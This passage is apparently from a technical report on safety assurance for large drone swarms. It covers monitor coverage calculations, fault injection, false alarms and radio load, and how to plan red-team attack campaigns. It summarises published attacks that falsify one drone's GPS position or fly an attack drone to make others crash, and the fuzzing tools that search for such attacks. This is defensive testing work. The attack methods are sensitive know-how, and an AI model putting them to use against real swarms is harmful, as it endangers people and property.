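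The monitor has to act before a faulty motor tips the drone too far to recover. Giacomossi and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds, half for detecting the fault and half for responding. In their example, a thrust imbalance of 60 newtons acts on an arm half a metre long, and the drone's roll moment of inertia is 0.25 kg·m². The drone would tip by 30 degrees, the limit for recovery, in about 93 milliseconds, so in the worst case the response would come about 7 milliseconds too late.

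To estimate the crash rate, they use a Markov model, which consists of a few states and the rates of moving between them. The drone is working normally, degraded but under control, or crashing. The *coverage* $C$ is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches. If $\lambda_{FC}$ is the flight computer's failure rate and $\lambda_M$ is the rate of undetected hardware failures in the monitor, the crash rate is approximately

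$$\lambda_{\text{crash}} \approx \lambda_{FC}(1-C)+\lambda_M.$$

The target for an uncontrolled crash is $10^{-7}$ per hour. With $\lambda_{FC}=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_M=10^{-8}$,

$$10^{-4}(1-C)+10^{-8}<10^{-7}, \qquad 1-C<0.0009, \qquad C>0.9991.$$

The monitor may therefore miss at most nine dangerous faults in 10,000. A tester can check this by fault injection, deliberately causing faults and recording whether the monitor catches them. About 3,300 representative faults without a miss would support a coverage of 0.9991 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating the crash rate directly would take 30 million failure-free hours.

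A more reliable flight computer reduces the number of faults to inject but increases the operation needed to show that it is so reliable:

| Flight computer failures per hour | Coverage needed | Injected faults without a miss | Failure-free hours to support the computer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99991 | 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9991 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.991 | 330 | 300,000 |
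| 10⁻⁶ | 0.91 | 32 | 3 million |

These tests still leave out $\lambda_M$. Supporting a rate of $10^{-8}$ through operation alone would take 300 million failure-free hours. Giacomossi and colleagues treat this rate as a design requirement, so evidence for it would have to come from component data and circuit analysis.

### Assumptions behind the crash rate

The safety argument assumes in several places that failures are independent. For navigation, Giacomossi and colleagues assume that each of two channels fails at $10^{-4}$ per hour and square this to get $10^{-8}$ for both failing together. If 1% of each channel's failures had a shared cause, both would fail together at $10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the limit for a crash. A shared cause is plausible because both channels run the same navigation software. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could also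 make the monitor fail together with the mission computer, which runs the swarm software.

The model also leaves out a second failure on the way back to base. Giacomossi and colleagues put its probability at $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which they wrongly describe as below the limit of $10^{-7}$. Leaving it out was still reasonable, because the second failure matters only after a first one, which happens at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour. The combined rate is $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is below the limit.

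Collisions are harder to cover because their target is $10^{-9}$ per hour. To meet it with a coverage of 0.9991, the swarm software must send dangerous trajectories no more than about once in 900,000 hours, which is a demanding requirement for software that the design treats as untrusted. This calculation also assumes that the monitor catches bad trajectories as reliably as it catches computer faults, which needs its own injection tests. The swarm planner and the last-moment collision avoidance run on the same mission computer, so one fault there could affect both.

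The calculation gives a test team a numerical target, but it is not evidence that any monitor meets it. Giacomossi and colleagues leave hardware tests and fault injection to future work.

### Choosing which faults to inject

The 3,300 faults must resemble those that occur in service. Suppose 1% of real faults are of a kind that the monitor always misses and the testers never inject. The monitor could pass every test, but its true coverage would be at most 99%, and the crash rate would be about $10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the target.

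Testers should therefore group the faults by type and severity, estimate how common each group is, and inject enough from each. *TreeFI* (2026) does this for flipped bits in neural networks, choosing the number of injections to reach a stated confidence level and margin of error. For a swarm monitor, the groups should include stuck sensors, wrong clocks, wrong positions and neighbours that stop transmitting.

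Stuck sensors need particular care. Borghoff and colleagues' monitor rejected old sensor readings by comparing their timestamps with a clock. When the clock froze, the monitor kept accepting the last reading from failed sensors in all ten runs. The monitor should have its own timer, and testers should stop both the clock and the sensors.

A test of a monitor should count only the injected faults that take effect. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of software agents, 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults received none. If the same share of 3,300 injections failed to take effect, about 2,900 would remain, too few to show that the monitor meets the required coverage.

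A controller update can change a monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed vision model to judge whether a simulated robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. As the arm's success rate rose from 67% to 97%, the share of one common failure that the model missed rose from 31% to 50%. Training had removed many of the obvious failures, so the tray's edge hid the mistake in a larger share of those that remained. Undetected failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, but multiplying the new failure rate by the old miss rate would have underestimated them. Testers should repeat the injection tests after every major controller update.

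### Worst-case timing

A monitor has to detect the danger, decide and stop the drone before a collision. Testers should time this whole sequence on the actual hardware, with the processor busy, the radio channel full and the battery low. The longest time measured in a test is not a guaranteed maximum. For example, broadcast times jumped between the two phases of Phillips and colleagues' flights.

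Analysis can support the measurements. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. Engineers proved that the generated code was correct, then tested how much time and memory it used and whether it crashed. Swarms add a difficulty because neighbours come and go, and a monitor might create a new data stream for each new neighbour. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) explains that earlier methods for checking a monitor before flight, such as bounding its memory use, are inadequate if the monitor creates streams during operation.

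In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) found that limited deceleration leaves a safety shortfall that tuning their controller cannot remove. They compensate with a larger safety margin, so the test should measure stopping distance at top speed, with a full load and a tailwind.

### False alarms

A report on a monitor's coverage also needs to give its false alarm rate, because a monitor that made every drone brake all the time would never miss a danger. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a system that guides aircraft to land using camera images. Two monitors together removed over a third of the hazard, but they also rejected many images that the system would have handled correctly.

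False alarms can be dangerous. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The roll was real, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the more harm a false alarm can do, the stronger the evidence must be that the monitor will not raise one.

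The monitor of Phillips and colleagues would probably raise many false alarms in a fast formation, because it compares boxes covering each drone's next four seconds of flight rather than the drones' positions at the same instant. If two drones fly in line at 10 metres per second, 30 metres apart, the follower will reach the leader's current position in three seconds. Their boxes therefore overlap and both drones brake, even though the gap between them is not shrinking. At 20 metres per second, drones flying in line would need to be more than 80 metres apart to avoid this.

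Even rare false alarms add up in a large swarm. If each agent brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, a swarm of a million has a false alarm every 3.6 seconds on average. A ground crew could hardly check each one before sending the all-clear.

### Many agents braking together

Each drone that stops becomes an obstacle to those behind it, so tests with two drones are not enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) simulated a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When the simulation included three aircraft, two came within 175 feet (about 53 metres) of each other, a near collision by aviation standards.

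Collision avoidance can also make dense traffic harder to manage. In the simulations of *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an inefficient avoidance system at high traffic levels led to more encounters with several aircraft at once, which are harder to resolve. *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport* (2026) found that avoidance manoeuvres became much more frequent once the simulated airspace held more than 121 drones. That number applies only to the airspace and avoidance method in the model, but a swarm may well have a threshold of its own.

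In a dense crowd, a monitor may have no safe command left because the separation rules for several neighbours can conflict (*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, 2016). Robots can also deadlock, or come to a standstill. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) showed that this happens when the robots are on the verge of breaking the safety limit. Wheeled robots can wait in a deadlock, but hovering drones use up their batteries and may then all have to land at once.

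Testers should trigger braking in one agent, then in a tenth of the swarm, then in the whole swarm, at the highest permitted density and speed. They should record the smallest separation, how far the braking spreads and how long the swarm takes to move again. The test should include agents above and below each other. In a simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, a software error sent two drones to the same place, and they collided because each drone's only proximity sensor pointed forwards and did not cover the angle at which they met.

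The return flight also needs testing. Giacomossi and colleagues prevent collisions among returning drones by giving each its own altitude. If the altitudes are 3 metres apart, 100 drones need about 300 metres of vertical airspace, so the method does not scale to very large swarms.

### Message load as the swarm grows

Radio traffic depends on how many agents are in range of each other. *Traffic Simulation in Ad Hoc Network of Flying UAVs* (2026) attributes the heavy packet loss in dense drone networks to congestion, interference and the extra messages that maintain routes. In flight tests for *WiSwarm* (2022), ordinary WiFi let only two drones at a time track moving cars, mainly because packets collided. Scheduling the messages raised the number to five.

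Phillips and colleagues also recommend giving each agent its own time slot, but the radio's speed limits how many agents even a perfect schedule can fit. A box with lower and upper limits for three position and three velocity values contains 12 numbers, which take 384 bits at 32 bits each. At 250,000 bits per second, a common speed for low-power radios, about 325 agents could each send one box every half second, with no room for addresses, error checks or repeat transmissions.

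The number of agents that need to hear each other can easily exceed this. Two drones 80 metres apart, flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each, can meet in four seconds. In a flat layer with agents spaced 10 metres apart, each agent has about 200 others within 80 metres. In a three-dimensional swarm with the same spacing, each has over 2,000.

Testers should increase the number of transmitting agents in range step by step, without changing the monitor's settings. They can add radios on the ground instead of flying more drones. At each step, they should repeat the forced collisions and record the share of messages received, the longest silence between any two agents and the time left when braking begins. The highest load at which the monitor still meets its limits then becomes one of the operating conditions in the claim.

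## Running and reading an attack campaign

Injecting faults tests whether a swarm survives the failures its testers thought of, but an attacker can look for combinations nobody considered. A swarm therefore also needs an attack campaign, in which a team of testers (the red team) spends a fixed amount of effort trying to break a stated safety property, using only means a real attacker might have.

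### Planning the campaign

The team should settle these points in writing before the first attack:

1. Target. The team picks a safety property and a measurable event that breaks it, such as two agents coming within a metre of each other. It also flies the mission many times without an attack, because some missions fail anyway.
2. Access. The plan lists what the attackers may know and what they may touch. It is safest to give them the design documents and control software, since a real attacker might obtain both.
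3. Budget. The plan fixes the number of people, days, simulated missions and flights.
4. Stopping rule. The team normally spends the whole budget even if it succeeds early, because the first weakness it finds may not be the only one. Any rule for stopping sooner has to be in the plan.
5. Independence. The attackers come from outside the development team and report to whoever will judge the claim. Developers answer questions but do not choose the attacks or edit the results.
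6. Site. As with injected faults, the attacks begin in simulation and continue with a few widely spaced agents, over closed ground. The safety crew has a separate way to stop every agent, which the attackers may not touch. False satellite signals could mislead aircraft, so testers should alter position readings in software or work in a shielded room.
7. Logging. The team records every attempt, including the failures. For each agent, the log gives the true position from an independent tracking system, the position the agent believed it had, and the messages it sent and received.
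8. Repair and retest. After a fix, the team repeats the successful attack and then the whole search, because a fix can cause a new problem.

The access rules determine what the results cover. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker know the mission and the control algorithm and fly drones near the swarm, but not tamper with the swarm's hardware or software. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) lets the attacker falsify one drone's GPS position, but not add drones or alter messages. Neither study covers an attacker who has captured a drone and can send messages as a member of the swarm.

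One flaw Jung and colleagues found shows why independence matters. In one algorithm, the leader drone had no rule for avoiding its followers because the developers expected it always to fly ahead of them. An attack drone could push the leader back among its followers. A developer planning the tests would probably have made the same assumption.

### Four classes of attack

| Class | What changes for the swarm | What it can reveal |
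|---|---|---|
| False position | An agent is wrong about where it is | Whether one agent's error can send others off course |
| Lost messages | Agents hear some neighbours late or not at all | Whether agents rely on outdated information |
| Hostile agent | A member of the swarm sends false information | Whether one member can steer the group or stop it agreeing |
| Physical obstruction | An outside object gets in the way | Whether the rules for avoiding, staying together and reaching the goal conflict |

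Some of these disturbances also happen by accident. The operator says this happened to the radio signals in Sydney. Yao and colleagues mention a show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed because of satellite jamming. A swarm that fails under a mild attack may therefore be unsafe even where nobody attacks it.

### How one agent's error makes another crash

The drone that crashes may not be the one under attack. Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres per second must move 2 metres left to clear an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Its avoidance rule moves it left at 1.5 metres per second, so it will have moved 3 metres by the time it reaches the obstacle. Now suppose an attack makes a neighbour on its right report a position 10 metres too far to the right. If the rule for staying together adds 0.1 metres per second for each metre of distance, the false position pulls the drone right at an extra 1 metre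 per second. The drone then moves only 1 metre left and hits the obstacle.

These numbers are invented, but Yao and colleagues found crashes of this kind in simulation. The falsified position was only 5 or 10 metres off, which many detectors ignore because ordinary satellite errors can be as large. An investigator who examined only the wrecked drone would find that it had followed its rules, so the log has to include the messages it received from its neighbours.

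A moderate disturbance can be more dangerous than a stronger one. In these simulations, a brief error left the drone on its original side of the obstacle, and a long one sent it safely past the other side. Only an error of intermediate length caused a crash. A team that tests only "no attack" and "maximum attack" could miss such a crash.

### Automated searches for weaknesses

Programs can try far more attacks in simulation than people can. Wei, Timmis and Alexander were already working on this in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2017), where they noted that there was little evidence that swarms are inherently dependable. Most later tools use fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures.

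Jung and colleagues' tool, SwarmFlawFinder, adds an attack drone that crowds, follows or separates members of a simulated swarm without touching them. The tool then removes one object at a time, such as the attack drone, an obstacle or a swarm member, and measures how each drone's path changes. If this pattern of influences is new, the tool makes the next test similar to the current one, and otherwise it tries a very different test. Fuzzing tools usually choose tests by the share of program code executed, but Jung and colleagues did not use this measure because a few tests run most of a drone's code.

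Jung and colleagues tested four algorithms with 4, 8, 10 and 15 drones, for 24 hours each. They counted a mission as failed if a drone crashed or the swarm took more than about twice its usual time. Of 5,994 missions, 4,684 failed. They sorted the failures into 42 distinct flaws with 15 root causes, and reproduced some of the crashes with real drones. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 flaws. A version of their method that chose tests without the influence measure found fewer failures, and it missed three of the flaws even when confined to the most promising area.

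Jung and colleagues then fixed the flaws and ran the search again for 24 hours. Each fix worked on its own, but combining all the fixes for one algorithm revealed a problem that retesting them one at a time would have missed. Two of the fixes conflicted, and both flaws came back until the researchers retuned two settings.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) introduced SwarmFuzz, which searches for false-position attacks. It flies the mission without an attack and graphs how strongly each drone influences the others. It then attacks the most influential drones first, searching for the timing that brings another drone closest to an obstacle. Its 2026 successor doesn't use the graph. It compares a flight without an attack to one with the longest attack, and if a drone that wasn't attacked passes an obstacle on different sides in the two flights, it searches the attack durations in between.

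Yao and colleagues tested two controllers, with 100 simulated missions in each setting. The flocking controller, named after Vicsek, gives priority to keeping formation. The exploration controller, named after Olfati-Saber, gives priority to avoiding obstacles. The table shows the share of missions in which the tool made a drone other than the attacked one crash or stop making progress:

| Controller and tool | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
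|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking, first tool | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Flocking, first tool | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Flocking, successor | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Flocking, successor | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Exploration, first tool | both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploration, successor | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Exploration, successor | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

No drone crashed in the missions without an attack. All the tests ran in a simulator without wind or other environmental noise, so the percentages may not carry over to real flights.

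*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) continuously measures how far the swarm is from breaking its rules on distance, speed and progress, and steers an attack drone to reduce that margin. In one algorithm, it found 24 distinct flaws, compared with 20 for SwarmFlawFinder. But it missed three flaws that make the swarm slow down or get stuck, because the drones crashed before they could run out of time. A campaign should therefore search for each kind of failure separately.

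*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* presents *Raven*, a tool that searches for false data that stays within normal sensor noise. In tests of two collision avoidance algorithms, a single false item could push robots off course or make them collide. The tests included small Crazyflie drones and revealed five design flaws.

### Why larger swarms failed more often

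Yao and colleagues attribute the higher success rates in larger swarms to crowding. Their drones all started within the same 50-metre range, so 15 drones were closer together than five.

But a larger swarm also gives the attacker more drones to choose from. In the first row of the table, the tool succeeded in 21% of missions with five drones. If each drone had the same independent chance of being vulnerable, the tool would succeed in 38% of missions with ten drones and 51% with 15. It actually succeeded in 36% and 54%, so crowding may have had little effect there. The same calculation for the successor gives 63% with 15 drones, well below the 83% observed, so crowding probably does matter in some cases. Tests at constant density would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of having more drones to choose from.

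The kind of failure can also change with swarm size. In one algorithm that Zhou and colleagues tested, collisions between drones caused 10% of the failures in a swarm of four but 68% in a swarm of eight. A team that had tested only four drones might have spent its time fixing obstacle avoidance instead of preventing collisions between drones.

None of these three fuzzing studies tested more than 20 drones. Searching much larger swarms would take a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that SwarmFlawFinder needs 19 extra simulations at each of 1,400 time steps to assess one mission with 15 drones. With a million agents, it would need over a million extra simulations at each step.

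### Resilient consensus

Some defences come with a proof. One of them protects agents that have to agree on a number, such as a common height, when a few of them are Byzantine and may send false information. LeBlanc and colleagues developed a method called W-MSR, in which each agent discards extreme values before averaging. The designer chooses $F$, the number of Byzantine neighbours an agent should be able to tolerate. In each round, an agent does the following:

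1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the $F$ highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose five drones can all hear each other and $F$ is 1. Four working drones propose heights of 40, 42, 44 and 46 metres, and a Byzantine drone always reports 100. The drone at 40 discards the 100, has no lower value to discard, and averages 40, 42, 44 and 46 to get 43. Each of the other three discards 100 and 40 and gets 44. After another round, the heights are 43.75, 44, 44 and 44. With plain averaging, all four would have moved to 54.4 metres in the first round and then kept climbing towards 100.

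The drones do not need to know which of them is Byzantine or how the whole network is connected, but the network must be robust enough. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no working agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours, the working agents always converge on a common value within the range of their starting values, whatever the Byzantine agents send.

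The five drones meet this condition, which for $F=1$ requires their network to be 3-robust. Of any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one has no more than two members, and each of those members can receive messages from at least three drones outside its group.

A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose a network has two groups of four drones, and each drone receives values from everyone in its own group and one drone in the other. An attacker would have to remove at least four drones to split the network. But if one group starts at 40 metres and the other at 60, with $F$ set to 1, the groups never agree, even with no Byzantine drones. Each drone receives only one value different from its own and discards it. The network is only 1-robust, because each drone has just one neighbour outside its group.

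Falling slightly below the requirement is not good enough either. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that for every $F$ above zero, some $2F$-robust network fails to reach agreement.

This is a serious limitation for the million-agent swarm. If the agents form a square grid and each receives messages only from its four nearest neighbours, a straight line through the middle splits the grid into two halves, and each agent has at most one neighbour in the other half. The grid is not 3-robust, so the theorem does not cover even one Byzantine neighbour per agent. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks that are as robust as possible with the fewest links, but a moving swarm would also have to maintain those links while flying.

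*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof by computer and found imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps. The researchers filled the gaps, so a safety case should cite the corrected version.

Agreement also does not prevent every collision. Drones can average their proposals for a common height, but not their positions, because each drone is in a different place. In the false-position attacks, every drone receives the same wrong position for the attacked drone, so the drones already agree on it. Yao and colleagues conclude that defences based on Byzantine agreement would not stop such attacks. They suggest comparing satellite positions with readings from the drone's other sensors.

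### Blockchain experiments with Byzantine robots

Another defence gradually takes away a Byzantine robot's ability to take part. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots, following earlier simulations by Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of it was white. The true share was 25%, but Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

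The robots kept a shared record, a blockchain, which no single robot could alter. A robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. A program stored on the blockchain rejected estimates that were too far from the rest and rewarded robots whose estimates it accepted. All robots also received a basic income of tokens, but less and less often, so robots with rejected estimates eventually ran short of tokens.

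Without Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine Byzantine robots out of 24, it stayed below 2.2 points. If nine of 24 robots reported 0%, a plain average would be about 15.6%, an error of over nine points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. Agreement took less than twice as long with 120 robots as with eight.

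These results are good evidence that small robots can run a blockchain, but weaker evidence that the system is secure. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their program. For example, the tests do not cover a robot that earns tokens with honest reports and then starts lying. The system also penalised two working robots in one run because their first estimates were inaccurate. The real-robot tests had only five runs per setting. They also used a fixed number of robots, which makes it harder for an attacker to add false members.

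Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) say such research has been limited to proofs of concept for particular tasks, and propose a more general version. The method still suits slow decisions, such as whether an area has been searched, much better than collision avoidance. The main experiments lasted about 15 minutes, while drones on a collision course may have only a few seconds.

### What an unsuccessful campaign shows

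A campaign that finds nothing shows that this team, with this access and effort, did not find a way to break the property. Like a search for failures in simulation, a campaign does not give a failure rate, because attackers choose their inputs and change them as they learn.

SwarmFuzz shows how wrong a failure rate calculated this way could be. The first version found no weakness in the exploration controller in 600 missions. Treating those missions as random trials would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of vulnerable missions, but the successor found weaknesses in an average of 86.5% of missions with the same controller.

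Successful attacks do not give a failure rate either. When Zhou and colleagues tested a four-drone swarm, about 2% of missions failed without an attack, 14% with a randomly placed attack drone and 90% with the full search. The swarm's software was the same each time, so the difference between 14% and 90% reflects the quality of the search.

A failed campaign can still be useful evidence if the team was skilled, had generous access and had found weaknesses in similar swarms. Evaluators can check the team's skill by planting a few known flaws in the software without telling the attackers. If the attackers miss most of the planted flaws, their failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that the swarm has none.

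### Estimating whether more testing would find something new

Testers can estimate how much a fuzzing campaign has left to discover. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. For $n$ tests, of which each shows one behaviour, the chance that the next test shows a new one is about

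$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. Suppose testers run 1,000 random missions and sort them by how the drones reacted. If 12 reactions occurred only once, the chance that the next mission shows a new reaction is about 1.2%. A new kind of failure would also be a new reaction, so its chance should be no higher than that.

For crashes alone, the zero-failure bound may be tighter. It would be 0.3% if none of the 1,000 random missions had a crash. The estimate of new behaviours is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it shows whether the tests are still revealing new reactions.

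The calculation assumes the tests are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes the testers can recognise a new behaviour. If they sort missions only by whether the drones arrived, they could count a near collision as ordinary.

A single test may also show many new behaviours at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), 100 tests produced 1,021 behaviours seen only once, most of them in the same test. The formula gives 1,021/100, or about 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such behaviour, which gives three out of 100, or an estimate of 3%.

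Guided searches cause a more serious problem. Tools like SwarmFlawFinder use each result to choose the next test, so the chance of finding a particular flaw can rise during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random tests substantially understate the risk in such searches. An engineer who relied on these estimates might end a campaign that needed to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

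Existing corrections are imprecise. Lee and Böhme compared three estimates on eight ordinary programs during guided fuzzing. One was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the other two were too high by factors of about 70 and 30. Overestimating wastes testing time, but underestimating could lead a team to stop while the search is still likely to find something.

A practical solution is to reserve part of the budget for purely random tests and calculate the estimate from those alone. The estimate then covers only what further random testing would find, not what a determined attacker would. Some teams use a simpler stopping rule. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of ending the search when it covers fewer than ten new program branches in 15 minutes. For a swarm, new drone reactions would be a better measure than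 new program branches.

### What to report

The report on a campaign should let a reader judge how hard the team tried and where it did not look. The entries below are for an invented campaign:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Full design documents and source code. Attackers could falsify one agent's position, block messages and fly two outside drones. |
| Effort | Four testers from another company, 30 days, 20,000 guided and 1,000 random simulated missions, 60 flights with 12 agents. The team used the whole budget. |
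| Coverage | False positions, lost messages and physical obstruction in simulation, but only the last two in flight. Of the random missions, 12 contained a reaction seen in no other mission. |
| Successes | Seven distinct flaws, three of which caused collisions. The team reproduced two in flight. The appendix gives the conditions and logs for each. |
| Fixes | Six flaws fixed and one left open, with a lower speed limit to reduce the danger. The team repeated every successful attack and 5,000 guided missions on the final software. |
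| Not tried | Hostile agents (captured members of the swarm with valid passwords), attacks on the ground station, two attacks at once, and swarms of more than 20 agents. |

The team should report the effort on the final software separately, as it does here under fixes. The other 15,000 guided missions helped the team find flaws, but they tested an earlier version. Access to the detailed logs may need to be restricted because they could help an attacker, but the assessor should see all of them, including the logs of failed attempts.
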